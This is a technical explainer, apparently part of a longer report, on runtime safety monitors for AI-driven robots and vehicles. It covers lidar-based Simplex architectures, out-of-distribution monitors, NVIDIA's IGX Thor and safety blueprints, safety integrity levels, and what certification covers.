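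This is good evidence for clear weather, though the researchers evaluated their own analysis. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the same vehicles and people appear in many successive frames. The test allowed measured distances to be too long by up to 10 cm plus 5%, which is 1.1 m at 20 m. A monitor has to add this error to its safety margin, because it will brake too late if an obstacle seems further away than it is, while one that seems too close only causes a false alarm.

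*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the guarantee to air taxis. It uses a more cautious rule, which counts an obstacle as certain to be detected only if two consecutive lidar points return from it.

### Perception Simplex and the safe top speed

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a monitor around this program. The monitor compares the obstacles in the lidar data with the objects the car's neural networks report. If the networks missed an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the monitor brakes. Otherwise the learned controller keeps driving.

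The height bound also gives a safe top speed. If the monitor must detect everything taller than H, it can rely on doing so up to x = (H − b)/k, or up to the lidar's range if that is shorter. Subtracting a safety margin leaves a distance D, within which the car has to react and stop. With a delay L and a braking rate a, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Suppose the warehouse robot's lidar has k = 0.03 and b = 0.1 m, and the monitor must detect a person lying on the floor, 25 cm high. Detection is reliable within 5 m. With a delay of 0.2 s, brakes that deliver 2 m/s² and no extra margin, the robot may drive at up to 4.1 m/s. If the monitor must also detect an outstretched arm 16 cm high, the distance drops to 2 m and the top speed to 2.5 m/s.

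For a simulated car that had to detect the back of a sedan, Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 m. They ran 2,400 simulations with different speeds and distances. Below the limit, cars whose networks had missed the obstacle crashed exactly as often as cars that braked from the first moment. Above it, they crashed more often.

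The calculation assumes a delay of 10 ms, but the slowest measured detection and response times add up to 48 ms. With that delay, the limit drops to 17.4 m/s. If the monitor also has to wait up to 0.1 s for the next lidar scan, the limit drops to 16.7 m/s. These differences are small, but the theorem holds only if the assumed delay is at least as long as the true worst case.

Weather matters far more. By the rule of thumb that Bansal and colleagues use, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated lidar's range would fall from 100 m to 10 m in haze, which would lower the top speed to about 12 m/s. In dense fog the range would be 1 m, but the lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 m away, so the guarantee would no longer hold at any speed. The monitor also needs a way to measure the fog, a problem that Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

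The guarantee covers only failures to detect an obstacle, and only obstacles that stand still or move away from the car. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. If the networks miss the deer, the monitor brakes. Once they detect it, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because hitting it may be safer than swerving into traffic and the monitor cannot determine which is safer. Stopping a robot that detects a person but keeps driving would therefore require a separate distance monitor.

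The monitor can only brake the car to a stop, not steer around an obstacle. It also has no information about where the lanes are, so it may stop the car for something parked beside the road.

### Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use the network

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce these false alarms by letting information flow both ways between monitor and controller.

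Sending information from the monitor to the controller is easy to justify. The monitor sends the position of the missed obstacle and requests a new plan instead of braking at once. It then checks the new plan and brakes if that plan is still unsafe. Because of this check, the planner does not need to be trusted, as in the Black-Box Simplex architecture.

Passing information from the controller to the monitor is more controversial, and safety standards normally forbid a safety function from relying on unverified learned outputs. Synergistic Simplex uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how to respond to a missed obstacle. The monitor brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator if it is in a neighbouring lane, and ignores it if it is further away.

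To decide which learned outputs a monitor may use, Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a network of functions, with arrows showing how information and faults flow. They sort the functions by their position relative to the learned obstacle detector, the function the monitor guards.

| Class | Position in the diagram | Example | May the monitor use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector | Lane detection | Yes |
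| Upstream | Its output feeds the obstacle detector | Image preprocessing | No, because one fault could mislead both detector and monitor |
| Downstream | It uses the obstacle detector's output | Route planning | No, because this would create a loop that the analysis does not cover |

By the main theorem, using an independent function preserves the guarantee of Perception Simplex. If lane detection is right and the learned obstacle detector is wrong, the probability that the detector's error leads to a failure is zero. The theorem applies when the diagram has no loops and faults travel only along its arrows. The guarantee for the car also requires working sensors and stationary obstacles.

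The remaining case is the one in which lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error causes an accident by itself, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so without a monitor, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the monitor. The probability of an accident is then

- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex,
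- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a monitor.

With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 10%, 51% and 91%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety when both functions fail. They compare lane detection to the brakes, which are assumed to work in every Simplex design and which the car needs anyway.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a lane error can be harmless until the monitor relies on it. If the lane estimate jumps sideways by one lane for half a second, the car barely moves off course. But if the car's network has also missed a stopped truck ahead, the monitor may place the truck in the neighbouring lane and only release the accelerator, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked. At 15 m/s, the car covers 7.5 m in that half second.

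In simulation, the researchers tested the use of lane information with ten runs for each design and situation.

| Design | Missed obstacle in the car's lane | Missed obstacle beside the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | Crashed in all runs | Finished all runs, in 10.5 s on average |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in all runs | Finished 1 run, in 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane information only) | Stopped safely in all runs | Finished 7 runs, in 15.1 s on average |

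The improvement from one finished run to seven is unlikely to be chance. But the obstacle was beside the lane and not in the way, so even the unprotected controller had no collisions. The test measures false alarms and provides no evidence about missed hazards.

The researchers tested the other direction, from monitor to controller, in a different simulator because their driving network could not accept constraints. In that simulator, the car got past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs (74%), when the planner began to change lanes early enough. Nobody has tested both directions together in one system.

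### Are two functions independent if they share a sensor?

In the diagram, lane detection and obstacle detection are independent even if both use the same camera, because neither uses the other's output. But low sun can blind both at once, and the arrows between functions do not rule out this kind of common-cause failure. The assumption that sensors work does not clearly rule it out either, since a camera pointed at the sun may be working properly.

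Two functions can be wrong at the same time much more often when their errors share a cause. Suppose each function is wrong in 1% of frames. If the errors were statistically independent, both would be wrong in 0.01% of frames. Now suppose the sun is low in 1% of frames and half of each function's errors occur in those frames. Each function is then wrong in half of the low-sun frames. If the errors are otherwise independent, both functions are wrong in about 0.25% of all frames, 25 times as often.

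In the simulated car, the lane and obstacle estimates also come from the same driving software, TransFuser++, a single end-to-end network that takes in camera and lidar data. Functions in such a network usually share many layers, so both estimates can be wrong at once even when the sensors recorded the scene perfectly.

The tests could not have revealed this, because lane detection kept working normally, in daylight and clear weather. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the controller's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. A better test would degrade the camera image itself, with glare, rain or a dirty lens, and count how often both estimates fail in the same frame. If that happens more often than expected from their separate error rates, the functions are not independent.

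The verified lidar detector is less exposed to this problem because a lidar provides its own light, so darkness does not affect it. Bad weather can still affect both the lidar and the camera. In Synergistic Simplex, the detector and TransFuser++ also use the same lidar.

Learned information is less risky when it can only make the monitor more cautious. If a network detects a person where the lidar detects nothing, the monitor can slow the robot, and a mistake delays it by a few seconds. In Synergistic Simplex, however, the lane estimate can cancel braking, so a wrong estimate can make the monitor miss a hazard.

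### Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors watch the network instead of the surroundings. They raise an alarm when an input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs too much from the training data. The network is more likely to be wrong about such inputs. Examples include a type of object missing from the training set, an image damaged by a faulty sensor, and ordinary objects in unusual weather.

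Early results were poor. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets and concluded that overall they were no more accurate than chance. The first tried to reconstruct each image and raised an alarm if the result looked too different. The second compared the network's internal activity with its activity during training, and the third used the network's confidence in its answer. Scores ran from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for random guessing.

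Performance also varied a lot with the type of change. On German traffic signs, the reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 in heavy snow but −0.28 in heavy fog. On a mix of German and unfamiliar Belgian signs, the monitor of internal activity flagged about 90% of the Belgian signs but also wrongly flagged 61% of the familiar German ones. On familiar images, adding a monitor lowered the network's score from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64, because the monitors discarded many correct answers.

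The network in this benchmark had only about 100,000 parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about monitors built on today's much larger models. A more basic problem is that unfamiliarity does not reliably indicate danger. A network trained in summer may recognize people in winter coats perfectly well, and networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs. The best image classifier listed by Ferreira and colleagues in 2025 is right about 91% of the time on ImageNet, a standard test set that resembles its training data. A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar images would miss most of the remaining 9%. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch.

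Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, add different amounts of haze and blur to images of road signs and measure how often a sign-reading network is still right. They then train a second network, the monitor, to estimate this accuracy from the image alone. In their example, the car drives normally if the estimate is above 70%, slows down if it is between 40% and 70%, and otherwise hands over to a human or stops.

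This measures danger more directly than unfamiliarity does, but the monitor learns only from the kinds of damage its developers simulate. It also receives the same images as the network it checks, so if a tree hides a sign, both networks may receive a sharp image of leaves.

### Pre-VLA and shared weaknesses

Newer monitors can build on foundation models, which handle images far better than the small network in the 2021 benchmark. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor to a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. The controller proposes five successive commands at a time. The monitor feeds the camera image, the instruction, the arm's position and the proposed commands into a large, unmodified pretrained network. A small added network then uses the large network's internal representations to estimate whether the commands are good.

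On a separate test set drawn from simulated tasks, Pre-VLA let through 2% of the bad command sequences and rejected 4.9% of the good ones. The arm completed 37.6% of its tasks with the monitor and 30.8% without it, averaged over four groups of tasks with 10,000 attempts each. Choosing at random among several proposals brought no consistent improvement, so the gain came from how the monitor separated good proposals from bad ones.

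Pre-VLA is better described as a quality filter than as a safety monitor. If it rejects a proposal, the controller tries again, up to five proposals in total. If it rejects all five, the arm carries out the one with the best predicted score, even if all five would hit somebody's hand. The score comes from reinforcement learning and is based on progress at the task, with penalties for collisions and dropped objects. The labels do not single out harm to people. The filter is switched off for the first 20 steps of each task.

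Each check takes about 184 ms. At the warehouse robot's speed, that much extra delay would add 0.66 m to the distance it needs to stop for a person walking toward it.

Reusing a foundation model also limits how independent the monitor can be. If the pretrained network represents a glass door and an open doorway the same way, the small network on top cannot distinguish them, however well Sun and colleagues train it. A controller built on a similar model may confuse them too, and then the monitor approves a command that moves the arm through the glass.

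Safety depends on how often the monitor approves a bad command that the controller proposed because it misread the scene. The 2% error rate does not measure this, because it is an average over bad command sequences from reinforcement-learning trials, in which a robot makes all kinds of mistakes. Measuring it would require testing the monitor on scenes chosen to fool the controller and reporting its error rate for those scenes alone.

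### Cameras that can mute a forklift's safety system

Sensors outside a machine can also improve its view. NVIDIA argues that walls, loads and passing vehicles block a robot's onboard sensors, while cameras mounted around the building can see past them. Its Outside-In Safety Blueprint, an open-source template for developers, uses such cameras to warn robots or change how they behave.

The system works in several stages:

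1. On the main chip, learned software detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images.
2. A separate component watches for unfamiliar images, blocked cameras and lost connections.
3. Another component combines reports from several cameras and passes on those with high confidence, discarding any that arrive too late.
4. A state machine, a simple program with a fixed list of states and transitions, runs on an isolated safety processor and tells the robot to stop, slow down or continue.

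NVIDIA's main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, its onboard safety sensors often mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklift moves very slowly or stops. When the forklift is inside and the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the state machine mutes the onboard safety system. It switches the system back on when a worker enters the area or a camera fails. According to NVIDIA, this makes loading faster and provides more reliable protection than onboard sensors alone.

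The argument has some merit, because muting the sensors in a controlled way is better than having operators bypass them. Outside cameras can also give earlier warning of a person the forklift's sensors cannot yet detect. Switching the onboard system back on when a camera fails is the right default.

But muting makes people's safety depend on the learned software. Engineers can verify that the state machine reactivates the onboard system whenever it receives a report that somebody has entered. If the network misses the person, no report arrives, and the state machine receives the same input as it would for an empty loading area. Running the state machine on a safety processor doesn't help, because the processor would reliably carry out the wrong decision. The check for unfamiliar images may not help either, since a network can miss a person in a clear, ordinary image.

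Even a low error rate adds up. Suppose 1,000 loading docks use the system, workers walk into each loading area ten times a day while the forklift's safety system is muted, and the cameras miss one entry in 10,000. About once a day, a worker would be near a forklift without the normal protection. Most would escape injury only because the forklift happened not to drive toward them.

The filtering in stage 3 can make this worse. Requiring high confidence is sensible for a report that an area is empty, but dangerous for a report that a person has entered, because a worker half hidden behind a pallet may produce only a low-confidence detection. Even a late report of a person should reactivate the onboard system. NVIDIA lets developers customize these rules, so they can set a strict test for muting protection and a lenient one for switching it back on.

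Developers also have to supply part of the safety evidence. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* explains that the blueprint takes in the output of a perception system but does not include one. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the state machine can run on the main processor instead of the safety processor, but this gives up the isolation between them. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for trailer loading. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* reported that the blueprint was available only in early access at launch.

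A warehouse could keep most of the benefit while depending less on the network. A light curtain across the entrance to the loading area would detect anyone who walks through, whatever they are wearing, and the state machine could require both an unbroken curtain and a clear camera image before muting anything. The forklift could also keep a bumper switch active and drive slowly while muted. Someone would still have to check that no worker is already inside the trailer, because a curtain only detects people who cross it.

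## What does a dedicated safety processor add, and what does its certificate cover?

A dedicated safety processor shares few parts with the main computer, so most faults in that computer cannot disable the monitor. Its certificate covers how rarely its electronics fail and how carefully its maker developed it. The certificate does not cover whether the monitor brakes at the right distance or whether the cameras detect people.

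### What can go wrong on a shared chip

If the warehouse robot's monitor is an ordinary program on the same chip as the network, a software bug or a single electrical fault can break the assumptions behind any proof of the monitor's code.

The monitor might store its threshold of 3.32 m as 3,320 mm, which is 110011111000 in binary. If a stray particle flips the first bit, the number becomes 1,272, and the robot brakes 1.27 m from a person instead of 3.32 m. A bug in the camera software could also overwrite the number. In either case, the monitor's code would run exactly as proved, but with the wrong threshold.

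A large network can also leave the monitor too little computing time. A network with 7 billion two-byte parameters has to read 14 GB from memory each time it runs, or 280 GB per second if it runs 20 times a second. NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer module for robots, has a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second. A monitor that uses the same memory would have to wait for access to it.

A power fault can disable the controller and the monitor together. A clock fault is harder to notice. The monitor measures speed by counting marks on the wheel encoder during a fixed interval. If the chip's clock runs twice as fast as it should, the interval ends in half the time, so a robot driving at 2 m/s appears to be driving at 1 m/s. The monitor then keeps a distance of only 1.57 m, and it cannot detect the error using the same clock.

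### Remedies for each kind of fault

In lockstep, two identical cores run the same instructions, usually a few clock cycles apart, and a separate circuit compares their results. If the results differ, one core has a fault. The comparison doesn't show which one, so the processor stops the robot. The short delay helps the circuit detect errors caused by power dips, because a dip hits each core at a different point in the program. Lockstep doesn't detect mistakes in the program itself, because both cores calculate the same wrong answer.

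Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data, typically 8 for every group of 64 bits. It can correct one flipped bit per group and detect two, so it would restore the 3,320 in the example. But it does not detect a wrong number written by another program, because the memory calculates new check bits to match that number. To prevent that, the chip needs memory protection, a circuit that blocks each program from addresses outside its own area. Graphics processors can write to memory without involving the CPU, so they need a similar circuit.

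A watchdog is an independent timer that the monitor has to reset regularly, for example every 60 ms. If the monitor crashes or falls behind, the timer runs out and stops the robot. The watchdog needs its own clock, because if it shared the monitor's, a slow clock would delay both. Some watchdogs also require the monitor to send the correct result of a small calculation, because a crashed program can get stuck in a loop that keeps resetting the timer. No watchdog can detect a wrong decision that the monitor makes on time.

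Self-tests find faults in circuits that the robot rarely uses, such as the output that triggers an emergency stop. If such a circuit fails at a rate of λ per hour and the self-test runs every T hours, the average probability that the circuit is broken when the robot needs it is about λT/2. With λ = 10⁻⁶, this probability is 0.0012% for a daily test and 0.44% for a yearly one.

Separate power regulators and clocks deal with the remaining electrical faults. They work best with circuits that monitor voltage, clock rate and temperature, because a processor can make mistakes without shutting down when its voltage is slightly too low.

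### An output that the main chip cannot override

The monitor's decision has to reach the motors even if the main chip keeps sending commands to move. Many motor drives have an enable input for this purpose. The main chip sends speed commands, but the drive supplies torque only while the safety processor holds the enable line at the right voltage. If the safety processor detects a hazard, crashes or loses power, or if the wire breaks, the voltage drops and the motors lose torque.

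If a stop message sent over the robot's ordinary network gets lost, the robot keeps driving. The nuclear inspection robot of Benjumea and colleagues had a similar weakness, in that its wheels could start again when no new stop signals arrived. A safer design makes permission to drive expire unless the safety processor keeps renewing it.

A humanoid needs a category 1 stop to avoid falling, so its safety processor has to wait before cutting the power. During that wait, the robot depends on whichever computer keeps it balanced. If that computer is the main chip, the safety processor can ensure that the motors switch off, but not that the robot sits down first.

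The industry has not settled how much of this path needs safety-rated parts. Adam White of the chip maker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that the company is asking robot makers whether functional safety should cover only the microcontroller or also the power electronics that drive the motors. For a protective stop, it has to cover any part that could keep the motors running after the safety processor has tried to stop them.

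### Where to run the monitor

Engineers can isolate the monitor with software on the main chip, or give it hardware of its own.

| Placement | Shared faults it removes | What controller and monitor still share |
|---|---|---|
| Partition under a hypervisor | One program overwriting the other's memory or taking its processor time | The hypervisor's own bugs, the memory bus, power, clock and chip |
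| Partition under the verified kernel seL4 | The same memory faults, and bugs in the kernel code that separates the programs | The memory bus, power, clock and chip |
| Isolated island on the same chip | Also competition for cores and working memory, and most power and clock faults | The piece of silicon, its heat and the circuit board's supply |
| External microcontroller | Also damage to the main chip and overheating of it | Usually the circuit board, the battery and some wiring |
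| Separate safety PLC or FPGA board | Also faults on the main circuit board | The battery, unless it has its own, and any shared sensors |

A hypervisor divides one processor into virtual machines, each with its own memory and operating system. The AI software can then run under Linux while the monitor runs under a real-time operating system. This arrangement needs no extra hardware, but every guarantee depends on the hypervisor. A bug in the hypervisor could give the AI software access to the monitor's memory.

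seL4 is a very small operating-system kernel, about 10,000 lines of C, that can separate programs in a similar way. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the C code follows its specification, and they later proved that a program cannot change memory it has no permission for. This removes most of the doubt about the separating software. However, the proof assumes that the hardware works, so it does not cover a flipped bit in the kernel's own tables. The engineers also have to assign the permissions correctly. A proof about memory access does not limit how long a program waits for a busy memory bus either, so timing needs separate evidence.

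An island is a group of small processors on the main chip with their own memory, power supply and clock. *Designing Functionally Safe and AI Enabled Robotics Systems with TI Processors* (Jones, Narayanan and Goyle, 2025) describes the version in Texas Instruments' TDA4 family. Real-time Cortex-R5F cores sit in an isolated island, next to larger application cores and an accelerator that performs up to 32 trillion AI operations per second. The safety features include error-correcting memory, voltage and temperature monitors, and separate power and clock domains. The island should keep working if the application software fails.

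Jones and colleagues write that this reduces the need for an external safety microcontroller. Amazon's Proteus, a wheeled warehouse robot that drives among people, uses one of these chips and needs no external computer for control. NVIDIA provides both a safety island and an external microcontroller.

Either a safety island or an external processor can be reasonable, because the faults that an island can't handle often disable the whole chip. If a wheeled robot's chip overheats and shuts down, the enable line loses its voltage and the robot stops. The same fault could make a humanoid fall, so an external processor is more useful there, provided it can do something better than cut the power. An external processor also helps with partial damage, such as a surge that leaves the main chip running but locks the island's output in the "drive" position.

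Safety PLCs are industrial computers with their own housing, power supply and certified inputs and outputs. Factories have used them for decades to run light curtains and emergency stops. They are bulky for a mobile robot, and typical models need several milliseconds or more for each pass through the program. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. It can run a distance check as a fixed circuit, without an operating system, in a fraction of a millisecond. But it also needs protection from flipped bits, because a flipped bit in its configuration memory changes the circuit.

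### How the sensor data get there

Isolating the monitor achieves little if its inputs come through the main chip. Suppose the laser scanner sends its data to the island through the main chip. If the forwarding program gets stuck resending the last scan, the island still receives valid data, but the data shows the aisle as it was ten seconds ago, when it was empty.

The simplest solution is to connect the scanner directly to the safety processor. Where that is impractical, engineers use a safety protocol. The scanner adds a sequence number, a time stamp and a checksum to each message. The safety processor checks these, so it can detect lost, repeated, late or altered messages without relying on the computers and cables in between. PROFIsafe and CIP Safety, two common industrial protocols, work this way. NVIDIA's Edge Safety Link provides a basis for running them, and its Holoscan Sensor Bridge,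 which connects cameras and other sensors over Ethernet, includes a safety protocol for SIL 2.

These protocols protect messages from the point where a device creates them. If a neural network on the main chip sends "no person present", the checksum only shows that this judgement arrived unchanged.

### NVIDIA IGX Thor

IGX Thor combines several of these placements. Its main chip has 14 CPU cores and a graphics processor for the AI software. It also contains the functional safety island, a redundant set of processors with onboard memory and its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs. A separate safety microcontroller sits on the carrier board, the larger circuit board that holds the computer module.

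NVIDIA's June 2026 product brief describes how they work together. Circuits throughout the chip monitor temperature, clocks and voltages, correct memory errors, and test themselves. Error signals go to both the island and the microcontroller. Software at several levels also sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows it is still running. When an error arrives or a heartbeat stops, the island or the microcontroller can bring the robot to a safe state.

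Robot makers can choose between two software configurations. In both, the island and the microcontroller run small real-time operating systems. In the simpler configuration, all other software runs on Linux. The second adds a hypervisor, which runs Linux for the AI software and QNX for safety functions too large for the island. QNX is a real-time operating system with a long record in certified products.

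The brief gives different ratings for different parts and different kinds of fault:

| What NVIDIA rates | Automotive standard ISO 26262 | General standard IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| Development process, to avoid design mistakes in chip and software | Up to ASIL D | Up to SIL 3 |
| Random hardware faults, whole chip | ASIL B | SIL 2 |
| Random hardware faults, safety island | No separate rating | SIL 3 |

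The island's higher rating applies only to functions that run entirely on the island, so a buyer who reads only "ASIL D" or "SIL 3" could easily overestimate the whole chip's rating. If a safety function also needs a neural network on the graphics processor, the island's rating alone is not enough to establish that function's random-fault rating.

Some of NVIDIA's designs do use the main chip this way. NVIDIA's February 2026 brief includes safety architectures with two channels, each with its own input, logic and output. NVIDIA also suggests pairing different processors, such as the CPU and the graphics processor, to reach a higher rating together. The June brief includes an example of a safety function that itself relies on machine learning, with a safety monitor and a separate decision engine. Agility is building IGX Thor into the system that detects people near its humanoid robot, Digit.

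The benefit of two channels depends mostly on how many faults they share. Suppose each channel fails dangerously at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and engineers test both every day. If the failures were independent, both channels would be down together about 6 × 10⁻¹² times per hour. But if 5% of the failures hit both channels at once, the rate would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 4,000 times higher. Designers who put two processors on one piece of silicon therefore need strong evidence that the two rarely fail together.

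### What fits on the island

The island delivers up to 12,000 DMIPS, a benchmark score equal to roughly 12 billion simple instructions per second. The graphics processor performs up to 2,070 trillion low-precision operations per second, more than 100,000 times as many. This comparison is rough because the operations differ, but it is enough to sort the monitors described earlier.

| Task | Approximate work | Does it fit? |
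|---|---|---|
| Comparing 1,000 laser distances with the stopping distance, 20 times a second | 1 million instructions per second | Easily |
| FEARL's small decision network, with two layers of 32 units | A few thousand multiplications per decision | Easily |
| Finding obstacles in 10 lidar scans a second, with 170,000 points each | About 170 million instructions per second | Probably, if the data fit in the onboard memory |
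| Proving at run time that a new state is recoverable | Up to nearly a second on a desktop computer | Not in time for a fast control loop |
| A vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters | At least 14 billion operations per output step, and 14 GB of memory | No |

A dedicated safety processor has more than enough capacity for simple geometric checks, but not enough to run a large network that recognizes people in camera images. The most reliable processor therefore often runs the easiest part of the safety function, as in NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint.

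### What 100 milliseconds of delay means

The robot's reaction time of 0.2 s has to cover everything from the laser pulse to the brakes. The designers might divide it as follows:

- 40 ms for a complete laser scan
- 10 ms to send the data to the safety processor
- up to 50 ms until the next check starts
- 5 ms for the calculation
- 5 ms for the stop signal to reach the drives
- 90 ms for the brakes to engage

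Suppose an external safety processor, an extra protocol and a second comparison add 100 ms. The robot covers another 0.20 m in that time and the person another 0.16 m, so the monitor has to act at 3.68 m instead of 3.32 m. If the designers forget to raise the threshold, the robot is still moving at 0.4 m/s when it reaches the person. Instead of raising the threshold, they could limit the robot's speed to 1.82 m/s, about 9% slower than before.

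A separate processor may still be the better choice because the threshold depends on the slowest possible reaction, not the average. A monitor on the main chip might normally react in 0.15 s but occasionally need 0.5 s when the network is busy, so an isolated monitor that always reacts within 0.3 s allows a shorter distance. Engineers also have to include the delays added by the remedies in this calculation. For instance, if the monitor crashes just as a person steps out, the watchdog may need its full 60 ms to detect the crash, which adds 0.22 m.

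### What SIL 1, 2 and 3 mean

The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it no longer protects people. For functions that a machine needs often or continuously, the limits are rates per hour. ISO 13849, the standard for machine control systems, has similar bands called performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest).

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Per year among 1,000 robots running day and night | Performance level with a similar rate |
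|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 9 to 88 | b or c |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 to 9 | d |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 to 0.9 | e |

A dangerous failure causes harm only if somebody needs the protection before anyone notices the fault. Engineers can calculate the rate of such failures without waiting millions of hours, because they have failure data from very large numbers of similar transistors, memory cells and connectors.

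The levels of ISO 26262, which run from ASIL A to ASIL D, are harder to convert because they depend partly on whether the driver could still prevent an accident, and a warehouse worker isn't driving the machine. For a chip, the best comparison is the share of hardware faults that must be either harmless or detected by the chip. For a single channel, ASIL B and SIL 2 both require about 90%, while ASIL D and SIL 3 require about 99%. If a chip had potentially dangerous faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, meeting the 90% requirement would leave 10⁻⁷ per hour, and meeting the 99% requirement would leave 10⁻⁸. SIL 3 for the IGX Thor's safety island is therefore a much stricter requirement than SIL 2 for the whole chip.

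The rates apply to the whole safety function, including sensors and brakes. Suppose the island fails dangerously at 10⁻⁸ per hour, the laser scanner at 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the brakes at 3 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the SIL 2 band. An island that never failed would lower the total only to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷, so better brakes could reduce it far more.

### What the certificate leaves open

IEC 61508 limits the calculated rate of random faults. Nobody can calculate the rate of design mistakes, such as misread requirements, so for these the standard prescribes methods such as reviews, coding rules, independent tests and traceable changes, which become stricter as the safety integrity level rises. A safety processor's certificate confirms that its maker followed these methods and that the calculated rate of random faults is within the limit.

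The maker of a general-purpose safety chip doesn't know which robot the chip will end up in. The certificate therefore comes with a safety manual that lists conditions, such as how often the robot must run the self-tests and what must happen when one fails. If the robot doesn't run these tests, its maker can't rely on the certified failure rate.

Most questions about the finished robot need other evidence:

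| Question about the warehouse robot | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| How often will a random fault in the processor disable the monitor? | The processor's certificate and failure analysis |
| Does the monitor's code follow its decision rule? | A proof or an assessment of that code |
| Is 3.32 m far enough? | Brake tests and a risk assessment of the robot |
| Does the scanner detect a person in dark clothing? | Tests of the scanner |
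| Does the robot stop in time on this floor? | Measurements in the warehouse |

If an integrator loaded an incorrect threshold of 1 m onto a SIL 3 safety island, the island would reliably apply it.

### "Capable", "inspected" and "certified"

Marketing for safety processors uses several words that sound alike.

"SIL 3 capable" means that engineers can use the part in a SIL 3 safety function if they follow its safety manual and the rest of the function also meets SIL 3 requirements. The term applies to the part, not to the robot that contains it. An outside body has confirmed the capability of some parts, but for others only the manufacturer has stated it.

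"Inspected" means somebody has checked a design or product against requirements and written a report. NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab checks whether robot makers have correctly built NVIDIA's hardware and software into their products. ANAB, an American accreditation body, has accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. Agility is using the lab to inspect Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity.

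"Certified" should mean that a certification body has confirmed that a specific product meets a specific standard. NVIDIA describes inspection as a step before certification. The robot maker takes the inspection lab's certificate to an agency such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions, which decides whether to certify the finished system.

NVIDIA calls the island of IGX Thor "SIL 3 capable", while James (2026) writes in *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI* that it is certified to that capability level. A reader could take this to mean that a robot with the chip is certified too. Comparing products requires knowing which body issued the certificate, for which part and version, against which standard, and under which conditions.

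The inspection lab should save time, because robot makers don't have to assess NVIDIA's components again for each product. But NVIDIA's lab has a conflict of interest, because it inspects products built on NVIDIA's platform. Accreditation addresses this to some extent, and the outside certification body provides a further check. If the lab and the certification body rely on the same earlier assessment of the chip, though, a mistake in that assessment would carry over into every robot that uses the chip. The lab already had 43 member companies when NVIDIA launched its robotics program.

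### Standards for AI in safety functions

Traditional functional safety standards call for developers to check software against a specification, but a neural network that detects people has no such specification. Andrew Johnston of the chip designer Imagination Technologies told Semiconductor Engineering that some current standards explicitly exclude AI from high-integrity functions, and that standards bodies are looking for a credible way to allow it in newer ones.

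The most general of the newer documents is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It distinguishes three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that detects people
- AI that controls the equipment while a conventional safety function protects people, as with the warehouse robot's monitor
- AI as a tool for developing safety functions

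TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail. When NVIDIA's lab inspects a robot against TR 5469, it can establish that the maker considered the right topics, but not that the robot met a set limit. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text as a national standard in June 2024.

Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to the German standards institute DIN, it covers the same three uses and is meant to supplement rather than replace existing functional safety standards. The British standards body BSI says it applies to all types of AI, gives specific details on machine learning, and considers how security threats can affect safety. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. NVIDIA still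 called the specification "upcoming" when it launched Halos for Robotics that summer.

NVIDIA also says that it leads the working groups for IEC 61508 and TS 22440. It sells hardware for AI safety functions, so it has an interest in rules that permit those functions. Companies often lead such groups because they have the expertise, and national standards bodies must approve the final text.

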